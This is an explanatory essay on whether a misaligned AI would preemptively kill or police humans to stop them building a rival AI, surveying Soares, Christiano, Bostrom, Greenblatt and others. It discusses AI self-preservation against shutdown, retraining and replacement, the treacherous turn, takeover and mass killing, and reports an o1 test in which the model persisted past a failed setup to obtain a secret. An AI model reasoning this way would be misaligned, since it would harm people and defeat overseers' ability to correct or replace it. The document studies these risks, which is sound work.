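# Whether a powerful AI gains by waiting while humans can build a rival

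## An AI that could be replaced or rivalled

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the writing about such systems asks whether they would try to take power from humans. When they would try is a narrower question, and the answer depends on what else humans might build. As long as people are free to develop AI, they can produce a successor, a later system that may replace or outmatch the present one. A powerful misaligned AI can respond with restraint, which means leaving humans alive, free and able to build further systems even though it could try to stop them. Or it can act early to stop them. The AI researcher Nate Soares expects it to act early, because humans who built one AI can build another. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on parts of the problem, mostly using decision theory, game theory and the study of war.

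Suppose a company owns an AI that does research for it. Training has left the AI with an aim of its own, to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, which only partly overlaps with what the company wants. The AI could try to escape human control, with, say, a 60% chance of success. The company's engineers are already training the next model.

The engineers have good reason to keep building a replacement. In the law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) observe that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty percent. Software companies routinely retire old versions. The law allows it, and governments would probably side with the company against an AI that resisted. The risk of retaliation therefore extends to anyone likely to help the company, although it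 is the company that benefits from the shutdown.

Decision theorists would compare the AI's options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If full success is worth 100 to the AI and defeat is worth 0, a 60% chance of full success has an expected value of 60. Whether restraint is worth more than 60 depends on how the engineers and the next model would affect the AI's goal in the meantime.

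Early action can be preemptive or preventive. Preemptive action means acting first because one believes the other side is about to attack, as when an AI learns that the engineers will erase it tonight and breaks out this afternoon. Preventive action means acting now because the other side will be stronger later, whether or not it plans to attack. An AI acts preventively if it breaks out this year because next year's model could defeat it, even though nobody has decided to use that model against it. A successor still in training gives the AI a mainly preventive motive, since the threat lies in what the successor will be able to do.

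Humans also make a choice, and their best choice depends on what they expect the AI to do. Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep right. An equilibrium can still be bad for both sides, which is why two sides that would both prefer peace may fight.

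### Three dangers to the AI's goals

Humans may switch the AI off or retrain it. Either would end its work on pi, but retraining can do more damage to the goal because a retrained AI may work against it. In a 2008 lecture, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of an arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a program able to make exact copies of itself need not care much about any particular copy, and that survival for such a program largely means keeping the same goals. Salib and Goldstein also include total human control among these dangers, because an AI that spends all its time on human projects achieves almost as little for its own goal as one that no longer runs.

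Replacement is a separate danger, because a better-liked successor can push the AI aside even if nobody deletes or alters it. Salib and Goldstein imagine a law that forbids a company to delete a misaligned model. The company could obey it and still give nearly all its computers to a more aligned model. How much the AI loses depends on the successor's goals. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes a case with no loss, in which a weaker AI gives way to a stronger one with the same goals. An AI that cares about pi would have no such reason to stand aside for a successor that wants what the company wants, or for one that is misaligned in a different way.

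The third danger is that the AI keeps running unaltered, but a rival system, whether a successor or another developer's AI, pursues competing goals and takes some of the resources it wants. Goals can compete without looking opposed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two are probably at odds if both projects could fail for lack of energy. A rival that moves first can do more harm than one that takes only a share, because, as Bostrom notes, an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already secured everything within reach. Even aligned AIs could be rivals if two groups of people in conflict each aligned one to their own interests.

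A promise from the company never to delete the AI would remove part of the first danger but not affect the other two. The AI would also lose nearly everything if it were shut down, whereas it may lose only half, or a hundredth, to a rival. How much a partial loss matters depends on whether the AI's goal is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. An AI that wanted only to keep one small archive intact could give up most of the world's resources with little effect on its goal, while one that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more.

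### Why different goals lead to the same interests

Pi is an arbitrary example, and most other goals would create much the same dangers. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made this argument with a chess-playing robot that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it tries to prevent anyone from turning it off. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it protects the goal. More computers, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, so it tries to get them, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people in the process. The argument doesn't assume that the robot feels fear or ambition. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and meant that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old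 nephew easily understood the logic but that some very smart adults still disputed it vociferously.

Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in the 2012 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. That thesis alone would make a superintelligent system very hard to predict, but his instrumental convergence thesis makes some prediction possible. He argues that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger.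 Filing a tax return, he notes, is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom thinks we shouldn't expect an AI to stop at a modest amount of resources just because it has no one to impress, since mature technology could put matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from outside it to compute better uses for the region and to build defences around it.

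It is disputed whether convergence on these aims would lead to a struggle with humans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve many different goals from the claim that the agent will in fact pursue power. To get from the first to the second, a defender has to show that the agent cares so little about everything else that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis, asking what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow still finds support for part of the thesis, namely a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that keep more options open later. Both biases are directly relevant to an AI that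 expects to be retrained or replaced.

Bostrom writes that when an AI cannot rule out other powerful AIs, strategic considerations complicate its convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". This caveat matters more here than in his paper, because an AI whose developers are about to finish a successor cannot rule out another powerful AI.

### AIs that would lack the interest

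According to Grace, systems with short-term goals would have little reason to resist any of the three dangers. A player who cares only about the current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to play better chess later. Similarly, an AI that cares only about this week's results loses nothing when a successor arrives next year. Grace suspects that developers have limited reason to train very long-term goals into their systems, since people seldom plan a century ahead, but she allows that such goals might arise unintentionally.

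Grace also mentions goals that are easy to satisfy. Bostrom gives a counterexample, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside for it. So a limited goal protects humans only if taking more resources has some downside for the AI, such as the risk of a fight.

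Other systems do not pursue anything consistently enough. Grace describes a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house, but would not look for strange new ways to do so or remove people who stood in the way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds similar conditions into his argument. He worries about systems that make and carry out plans using models of the world, where those models represent with reasonable accuracy what having power over humans would achieve. An AI without that awareness might not foresee the shutdown.

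An AI might also accept correction. *Stopping Superintelligence*, a short web essay, proposes to engineer the utility function (the measure by which a system ranks outcomes) so that the system accepts being turned off. People could then stop it, reprogram it and restart it. Omohundro's reasoning suggests why this acceptance would have to be part of the system's goal. In his talk, he considers operating-system barriers against self-modification, and even a built-in revulsion to it, and concludes that an intelligent system would look for a way around either, for instance by building a proxy to do what it cannot do itself.

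Even an AI that guards its goals may let them change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes systems that agree to a change in their goals because the alternative, such as shutdown, would serve those goals worse. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another exception, in which an agent might add a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms its other goals, and let its opponents see this so that its threats deter them. Bostrom mentions a friendlier version, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify this. Either commitment could be useful to an AI that wants a settlement with humans.

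### Three levels of power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power, which affect what a system can do to pursue its interests. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however badly its interests conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but faces a real risk if it tries. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

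A very weak AI has little choice but to comply, because it would lose if it resisted. It may comply only until it is strong enough to stop, a pattern Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it has enough power over all others to impose its aims on them without serious resistance. An AI that could disable every army and data centre except its own would qualify. Salib and Goldstein note that such a system might need nothing from humans and run no risk in attacking them. For the same reason, it can leave humans alone this year and overrule them next year, provided that no successor reaches its level in the meantime.

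An AI of intermediate power faces danger whether it attacks or waits. An attack may fail, and a failed attack makes enemies. Salib and Goldstein expect that an AI that killed one chief executive to prevent its shutdown would face reprisals from a much broader coalition. Waiting leaves the AI open to shutdown, replacement and rivals. Either mistake would be hard to undo. General theory also gives less guidance at this level of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

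The AI's place on this scale can change even if the AI stays the same. Grace argues that the standard for "human-level" capability keeps changing because the people an AI would have to overcome also have the latest AI tools. Each new model that obeys its owners strengthens them, so an AI that could have resisted last year may now be back at the bottom of the scale. It might also move up if it gathers money, allies or copies of itself while it waits.

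The middle range of capability is probably wide. Salib and Goldstein think it extends well above and below human level, and they expect it to be the most common case in the short and medium term. Even some systems far beyond human ability might fall within it if they still gained from trading with people. Grace gives another reason to doubt that AI will quickly move past this range. Most human power comes from knowledge and organisation that whole societies have built up, and the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person could speed up such a project, but she sees no reason to think it could replace all those people.

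### What could settle the question

Arguments from an AI's goals, and the decision models that quantify them, can show what a consistent agent would do given its odds of winning, its losses from waiting and the value it places on a share of the resources, but not what those odds are. Game models also include the humans' choices and can show whether mutual restraint would last, though the answer may depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Bargaining theory, which political scientists developed for wars between states, can show when two sides could make a deal that survives a power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning.

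When a rival was building dangerous weapons, some states struck first and others let it continue. Records of these decisions can show how leaders with real stakes weighed war now against a stronger enemy later, but states cannot copy themselves and are not owned by their rivals. Experiments on language models can show what current systems do when researchers tell them they will be replaced. The results are weaker evidence about stronger systems, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Studying deployed systems that help build their own successors avoids the artificial setting, but compliance from a system too weak to resist is little evidence of restraint. What developers promise those systems, and whether they keep the promises, bears on what an AI could expect in return for waiting.

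## The argument that humans are a threat because they can build another AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a short essay, Nate Soares asks what an AI that was completely indifferent to people would do with them. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. His main reason for expecting such an AI to kill everyone is that it could put the energy in living things, and the sunlight that keeps them alive, to other uses. But he thinks there is also a separate reason, which has nothing to do with energy. It has five premises:

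1. Humans who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, can build another unless something stops them.
2. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but the next one they build could endanger it.
3. Killing humans is easier for the AI than making everything it owns robust against whatever they build next.
4. Killing them is also easier than monitoring them closely enough to detect and shut down every attempt to build a rival.
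5. The AI doesn't care whether humans live, so it picks the easiest protection.

If all five premises are true, the AI preventively kills everyone, including people who have no plan to build another AI. The premise about monitoring comes from a footnote, in which Soares points out that people would be trying to subvert the monitoring and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares assumes the AI's indifference in the essay, and he told commenters more than once that he wasn't defending that assumption there.

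Two years later Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, refers readers to the printed chapter for the AI's motive for wiping us out. The supplement's answers rest mainly on two other points, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Both would hold even if nobody could build a second AI. Unlike the 2023 essay, the supplement addresses the question of indifference, which Soares had set aside and which his critics thought was the one that mattered.

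### Whether humans could build a serious rival

People who had built one superintelligence could almost certainly build another if left alone, because they would still have the engineers, the chip factories and the published research. But the second AI would threaten the first only if it could catch up.

One commenter on the essay doubted that humans could build a dangerous rival to an established superintelligence. The superintelligence would be much better than humanity at building superintelligences, so it would stay ahead, and its main problem would be whether the new systems it built for itself kept its goals. Someone replied that it could have both problems at once. The first commenter thought this would require a ceiling on intelligence some way above the human level. The first AI would quickly reach the ceiling and be unable to pass it, so a later human-built system could catch up.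 Without a ceiling, humans could produce a dangerous rival only during a transition, before any AI had become dominant.

The length of that transition therefore matters a great deal. Another participant in the thread estimated it with a public model of AI progress. In the model, AI takes slightly more than three years to go from doing 20% of AI research and development to doing all of it, then about six months to start approaching the physical limits of how smart a mind running on ordinary supercomputers can be. The participant did not take the six-month figure very seriously. If it is anywhere near right, though, only people whose next model is already in training could threaten the first AI, because a country starting from nothing would be years too late.

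The essay also refers to "the AI" as if there would be only one. If several AIs of similar strength already exist, killing humans removes one source of new rivals but leaves the existing ones in place. Humans might not be any safer, since the AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves without negotiating with people. The participant who gave the growth estimates put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80%, and compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while conquering everyone else. The comparison is a good reason to think divided AIs could still defeat humans. It gives little support to Soares's argument, because the colonial powers were hardly motivated by fear that the peoples they conquered would build a rival empire.

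### Stopping people without killing them

The largest gap in the argument is that the AI needs only to stop humans from building another AI, which does not require killing them. It could take away the technology people would need, or leave them some technology and police how they use it. Neither would count as restraint, since people would no longer be free to build further systems, but they might survive.

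A commenter suggested that the AI could simply destroy human technological infrastructure. Humans have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and eight billion people without modern technology would not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admitted that most people depend on a global supply chain to stay alive, so the outcome might be just as bad for them. Some people would still survive, whereas Soares concludes that no one would.

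Policing would be a gentler option, and another commenter argued that a superintelligence would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent police to every human. The police could also run people's habitat and its machinery, so nobody inside would have unsupervised use of the equipment needed to build an AI. The commenter estimated that the police would use little energy compared with human bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They would require no special invention, since they would be copies of the secure AI and robotics that the AI used everywhere else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar claim, that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity, and over any danger humanity might pose in future, can ensure its survival using few resources.

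Soares would answer that the people under guard are clever and hostile. They need to get round the monitoring system only once, so it has to catch every serious attempt. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the guards are than the people they guard. An AI that had just seized a few data centres and had no robots of its own would have to rely on cameras, software and human collaborators. People know how to deceive cameras and software, and how to deceive or bribe collaborators. An AI with millions of robots and guards much cleverer than any prisoner would face far less risk from human ingenuity.

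Policing could also become harder as building AI takes less computing power. In the growth model from the thread, algorithms become about a hundred million times more efficient in the final six months. If humans obtained those methods, they might need only a small fraction of the computers that the first superintelligence required. The AI could then no longer just watch the large data centres. It would also have to keep the methods secret or control small computers. This is an argument for having guards inside every settlement, which the estimate of several police per person already allows for.

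Killing humans has its own difficulties. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions that an AI might keep human allies for a transitional period by killing fewer people. An AI too weak to police humanity may also be too weak to exterminate it. One of Soares's commenters thought the first AI to try could feasibly fail, and another expected a long and destructive turf war between humans and a barely superhuman AI. Soares's argument works only if there is a range of power in which an AI can kill everyone but can't reliably guard them.

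Such a range may well exist, because it takes less skill to destroy a society than to supervise one. An AI that couldn't watch eight billion people might still be able to engineer a pandemic. But it would only need to kill enough people, or wreck enough industry, that the survivors couldn't make advanced chips. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect mass death than to expect extinction.

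Even if policing people took very few resources, that would not be enough to save them from a perfectly indifferent AI, because killing them might take even fewer. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts this, and says that survival depends on the AIs being aligned enough that letting humanity die out is not a straightforward choice, even when preventing it would take trivial resources. So the reply about policing works only if the AI has some reason, however slight, to keep people alive, such as caring about them a little or expecting to gain something by trade. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to go on caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Several of his critics think that minds formed by a messy training process could easily end up caring a little.

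### When an AI is more likely to kill

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most detailed reply to Soares in a comment on the essay. He agreed that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict with them, but thought this was especially plausible for a weak AI. A weak AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also have no reliable way to make humans harmless without killing them, which is close to Soares's own reasoning. Christiano thought the danger from humans would be negligible for a very powerful AI, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce it to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources.

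Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between powerful AIs. Suppose two AIs are competing for the solar system, and one can build its factories a few days sooner by wrecking the Earth's climate. Those few days hardly change how much the two can obtain in total, but they may make a large difference to which one obtains it, so an AI could sacrifice humans that it would have spared without a rival. Christiano also mentioned AIs with unusual preferences, such as an impatient one or one that wanted the Earth in particular for a data centre. He considered all of these more likely than an AI that killed people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

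Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He attributed the disagreement to different beliefs about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since such an advantage would keep any conflict short. This complicates his argument about rivals. If one AI quickly gains that advantage, humans have little time to build anything that could threaten it, and policing them becomes easy. If no AI does, a human-built successor is a danger, but the AI probably already faces other powerful AIs. The argument is strongest in between, when an AI is ahead of everyone but the next human project could catch up.

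The threat to people also depends on whether an AI is fighting a rival or preventing one. In Christiano's scenario, the AIs are already at war and humans are in the way, so people might be safe if the AIs made peace. Soares's AI kills people before any war to keep them from building a rival, so a truce with the other AIs would not help people as long as they could still build a new one.

### The probabilities that people gave

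Several participants gave numerical estimates of how likely AI is to kill people. These are personal judgements that cover every reason an AI might have for killing, so they don't measure how likely an AI is to act out of fear of a successor.

Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, more like 50% than 99%, but that Soares's essay did a bad job of explaining why the probability wasn't 1%. Soares gave no figure of his own, but he thought it unlikely that humans would survive but stay confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He was less sure about stranger possibilities, such as a small future for humanity in a zoo kept by aliens.

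Another participant first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and thought it would kill everyone in two thirds of those cases. When someone asked why the figure was so high, the participant gave "1/3 ish" instead. The participant has since edited the original comment to give perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die. The participant expected that keeping humans alive would take very few resources and that some AIs would be slightly nice or would have something to gain by it. In the edit, the participant was also less dismissive of the danger that a conflict between AIs and humans would kill nearly everyone.

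In notes he calls "pretty low-effort", Greenblatt expects about half of the people then living to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, and about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them.

Soares's motive belongs under the remaining cause, the takeover itself. Greenblatt counts an AI killing people under this cause if it has won without becoming totally dominant and those people still threaten it. He guesses that, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, the takeover kills about 25% of people on average but has a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share, since they would have more trouble securing victory without killing.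 If he is roughly right, the wish to remove a human threat could account for a great many deaths but very little of the risk of extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs would have any motive to spare people. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that they would have at least a small one, either because they care about people or because someone else would compensate them. A reader who shared many of his intuitions replied under the notes that he couldn't go above 10 to 15%. Neither had evidence from systems powerful enough to face the choice, and the wide gap between their estimates is a good reason not to rely on the totals.

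### People who hold an obedient AI

The incentive to stop others from building AI does not depend on misalignment. Suppose researchers solve alignment and a company has an AI that obeys its managers. Other companies and governments can build obedient AIs too, and one of them might eventually tell its AI to hide, improve itself and take over. This becomes more likely as more groups have such AIs. If the first to attack usually wins, even managers with no wish to rule anyone have a reason to stop the others early.

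In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that prevents anyone else from building a comparable system. Some writers use the term for taking control of the world permanently, and others for making sure that nobody else can do so in the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. If AI improves gradually, an early holder of a powerful system would probably have to use fairly conventional methods. It might hack competing projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate monitoring so that nobody could start again. The attempt could fail or provoke a nuclear war. A company's managers might not dare to try, and might consider it illegal and none of their business, while governments have more experience of taking such risks.

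This reasoning has a weak point that also affects the case of a misaligned AI. To win, the first attack must stop others from building rivals, so if it can win, a pivotal act can't be impossibly hard. If stopping them is too hard, the attacker's win won't last, because someone can still build a system that displaces it. An AI that killed half of humanity but left the other half able to train another AI would have made enemies without removing the danger. There may still be intermediate cases, where an attack would succeed but do terrible harm. Managers who were unwilling to launch such an attack this year could face a worse choice later, when more groups had powerful systems.

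It is also uncertain how often the first to attack would win. Attackers may have a large advantage in biotechnology and a much smaller one in other fields. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and deterrence and non-proliferation agreements have so far helped prevent a nuclear war between them. Some people expect a similar standoff between the holders of powerful AIs. It might be stable with a handful of governments but break down with hundreds of holders, although more holders would also mean more parties ready to unite against an aggressor.

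These managers differ from the AI in Soares's essay mainly because most people care whether everyone dies. The managers have the same reason to fear a second AI and nearly the same means of preventing one, but they would accept considerable sacrifice and risk to avoid mass killing. A few governments could declare a moratorium on further development, use their AIs to enforce it, and share the benefits widely enough that other countries accepted it. People outside the coalition would be alive, perhaps prosperous, and under surveillance in case they tried to build their own AI. Soares's critics imagine much the same life for humanity under an AI that chose to police it.

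## What humans and a rival AI would each cost in shared resources

Soares gives two reasons for an AI to kill people: they use resources that it could spend on its own goal, and they could build a rival AI. Sparing them would use a tiny share of the resources available to the AI, while a rival they built could take tens of millions of times as much.

### The cost of sparing humans

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from saving time. Building up industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to build more slowly. Christiano guessed that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He thought the delay would be hours or days if technology changed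 much faster than he expects, a scenario he finds implausible.

The resources lost to a delay can be estimated from the expansion of the universe. Distant galaxies recede until nothing sent from Earth could ever reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region within reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, well inside Christiano's range.

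Soares had argued that an AI could burn living things for energy, develop faster and so reach extra galaxies. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. The whole biosphere would then yield about ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun emits that much energy, counting all directions, in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano called the gain a rounding error compared with the month.

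Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also take very little of the Sun's output. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the Earth's share at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Human bodies alone need only 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion. Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent AI still wouldn't leave us the Earth's share, just as Bernard Arnault won't send a stranger $77, an equal share of his $170 billion.

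Christiano replies that most minds would probably care a little about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's fortune could give $77 to only a small fraction of possible causes, so being rich doesn't make him likely to fund any particular one. Similarly, an AI with vast resources would have to care about people specifically to spare some for them.

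An AI that places some value on human lives might still kill people to avoid a month's delay. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains a thousand units from every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the Solar System to spare them. But Ord estimates that at least a billion trillion stars are within reach, and at that figure a month's delay loses about 17 billion of them. The AI would therefore accept a delay of only about twenty minutes to spare everyone. It might still keep people alive in a way that uses fewer resources. Greenblatt mentions shelters on an Earth whose oceans have boiled away, or scanning people's brains and running them as software, which he thinks might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

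### The cost of a rival

Suppose that unguarded humans would build an equally strong rival with probability 0.1, and that the two AIs would then split all resources equally. The first AI's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of the total. That is 50 million times the share needed to spare humans, taking the top of Christiano's range. The probability of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it would have to fall to two in a billion for the expected loss to be as small as that share.

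The AI therefore has a strong reason to limit what people build, but a much weaker reason to kill them. Suppose policing people reduced the chance of a rival from 10% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from 5% to 0.05%, so policing would bring 99% of the benefit that the AI could get from killing everyone. Killing everyone might remove the remaining 0.05%, but if the attempt were 0.1 percentage points more likely than policing to end in the AI's destruction, it would add an expected loss of 0.1%, twice what it saved.

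Even with these numbers, the AI might still kill people. The remaining 0.05% is half a million times the share of resources needed to spare them, so an indifferent AI would choose between policing and killing people almost entirely by comparing the risks.

The figure of half also depends on when the rival appears. If the first AI had already sent spacecraft in every direction at nearly the speed of light, a later rival could hardly overtake them, though it could still attack the AI at home. If the first spacecraft were slow, the rival could send faster ones past them and reach far more matter, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. According to Ord, spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those travelling at nearly the speed of light.

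### The cost of delay

The best-known comparison of delay with risk is about humans. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of our local supercluster if we settled it. Even if they all needed biological bodies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our choices can speed up or delay settlement only by years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, would lose nearly everything. He calculated that reducing the risk of one by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

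Ord's later figures suggest an even longer delay. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and about three of them move out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, waiting around 50 million years would lose 1%, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. These percentages are much the same for any travel speed of at least 2% of the speed of light. Ord (2020) had already used the yearly figure in *The precipice* to reject a "grand strategy of haste".

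Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the annual loss at about 160 billion stars, enough for one major galaxy. Measured in stars, this is close to the estimate of three galaxies a year, since Ord's lowest total implies an annual loss of about 200 billion stars.

Both estimates assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Part of the evidence for this comes from exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distance. Centauri Dreams' *A Reversal of Cosmic Expansion?* reports that Young-Wook Lee's team studied 300 galaxies and found that the brightness of these explosions depends on the age of the stars, which could distort the measurements. If the expansion slowed instead, light could eventually reach any galaxy, so waiting would put none permanently out of reach.

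The same arithmetic applies to the AI that wants digits of pi. Without rivals, it could spend a million years improving its plans and lose almost nothing, so cosmic expansion gives it little reason to hurry. It would have to wait about 250 million years to lose as much to expansion as the 5% it expects to lose to a human-built rival.

An AI could also be impatient by nature, caring much more about this year than about the distant future. Similarly, Bostrom noted that utilitarians who care mainly about people now alive should put more weight on speed than other utilitarians do, because anyone who dies before the benefits arrive gets none of them. Greenblatt warns that an AI's slight wish to keep people alive may not be enough to save them if it counts a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. He adds that impatient AIs are more likely to accept a deal with humans and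 less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of the value might be gone by the time they finished.

Competition makes speed valuable even to a patient AI, as in Christiano's scenario of two AIs at war. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide all resources in proportion to their industry. If only one pauses for a month to spare humans, it will end up with a third of the resources instead of half. It loses a sixth of all resources by sparing humans, while an AI without rivals would lose one part in 60 billion. If both paused, each would keep its half and lose almost nothing.

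### Proportional and satiable goals

The examples so far assume that the AI's goal is proportional, meaning that half the resources give half the value. A satiable goal can be almost fulfilled with a small share. A simple formula for its value is r ÷ (r + 0.001), where r is the AI's share of all resources. With a thousandth of the resources, the AI gets half the maximum value, and each further addition of the same size adds less value.

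| Share of resources | Value of the proportional goal | Value of the satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Suppose each AI can either take a guaranteed half of the resources or attack, with a 60% chance of winning everything and a 40% chance of losing everything. The AI with the proportional goal prefers to attack, because the attack is worth 60% to it and half the resources are worth only 50%. The attack is also worth about 60% to the AI with the satiable goal, but half the resources are worth 99.8% to it, so it takes the guaranteed half. It would prefer even a guaranteed 1% of the resources to attacking.

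The second AI expects to lose very little to a peaceful rival. If humans build one with probability 0.1 and it takes half the resources, the expected loss is about 0.01% for the second AI, compared with 5% for the first. If the rival would instead destroy the AI, the expected loss at the same probability is 10% for either goal, because an AI that no longer exists can't use even a small share of the resources.

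Powerful AIs may not have satiable goals. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another AI. He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to try harder in general. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a way to restart it and made it print the secret the model was supposed to steal. This shows that the model persisted at a task people had set, but not that it wanted unlimited resources.

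Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a modest goal might build a successor without such limits because that was an easy way to get the job done. And if training gives an AI a hundred different desires, at least one of them will probably always benefit from more energy. Bostrom suggests that people, too, might keep benefiting from more resources. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but future technology might let people turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't clear that the benefits would diminish.

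An AI with even one unlimited desire would want all the resources, but it might not fight for them. Suppose that nine tenths of an AI's value comes from the satiable goal in the table and one tenth from the proportional goal. Half the resources would give it about 95% of the value of having them all. It would take the other half if it could do so without risk or sacrifice. But it would choose a guaranteed half, or even a guaranteed 1%, over the 60% gamble. So Yudkowsky may be right that powerful AIs would leave no sunlight unused, but they might still prefer dividing the resources to fighting a war over them.

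### Whether two AIs would fight or divide the resources

One commenter on Soares's essay thought AIs could always trade with one another unless their preferences were exactly opposed. Another replied that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons, and that it wasn't clear why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans.

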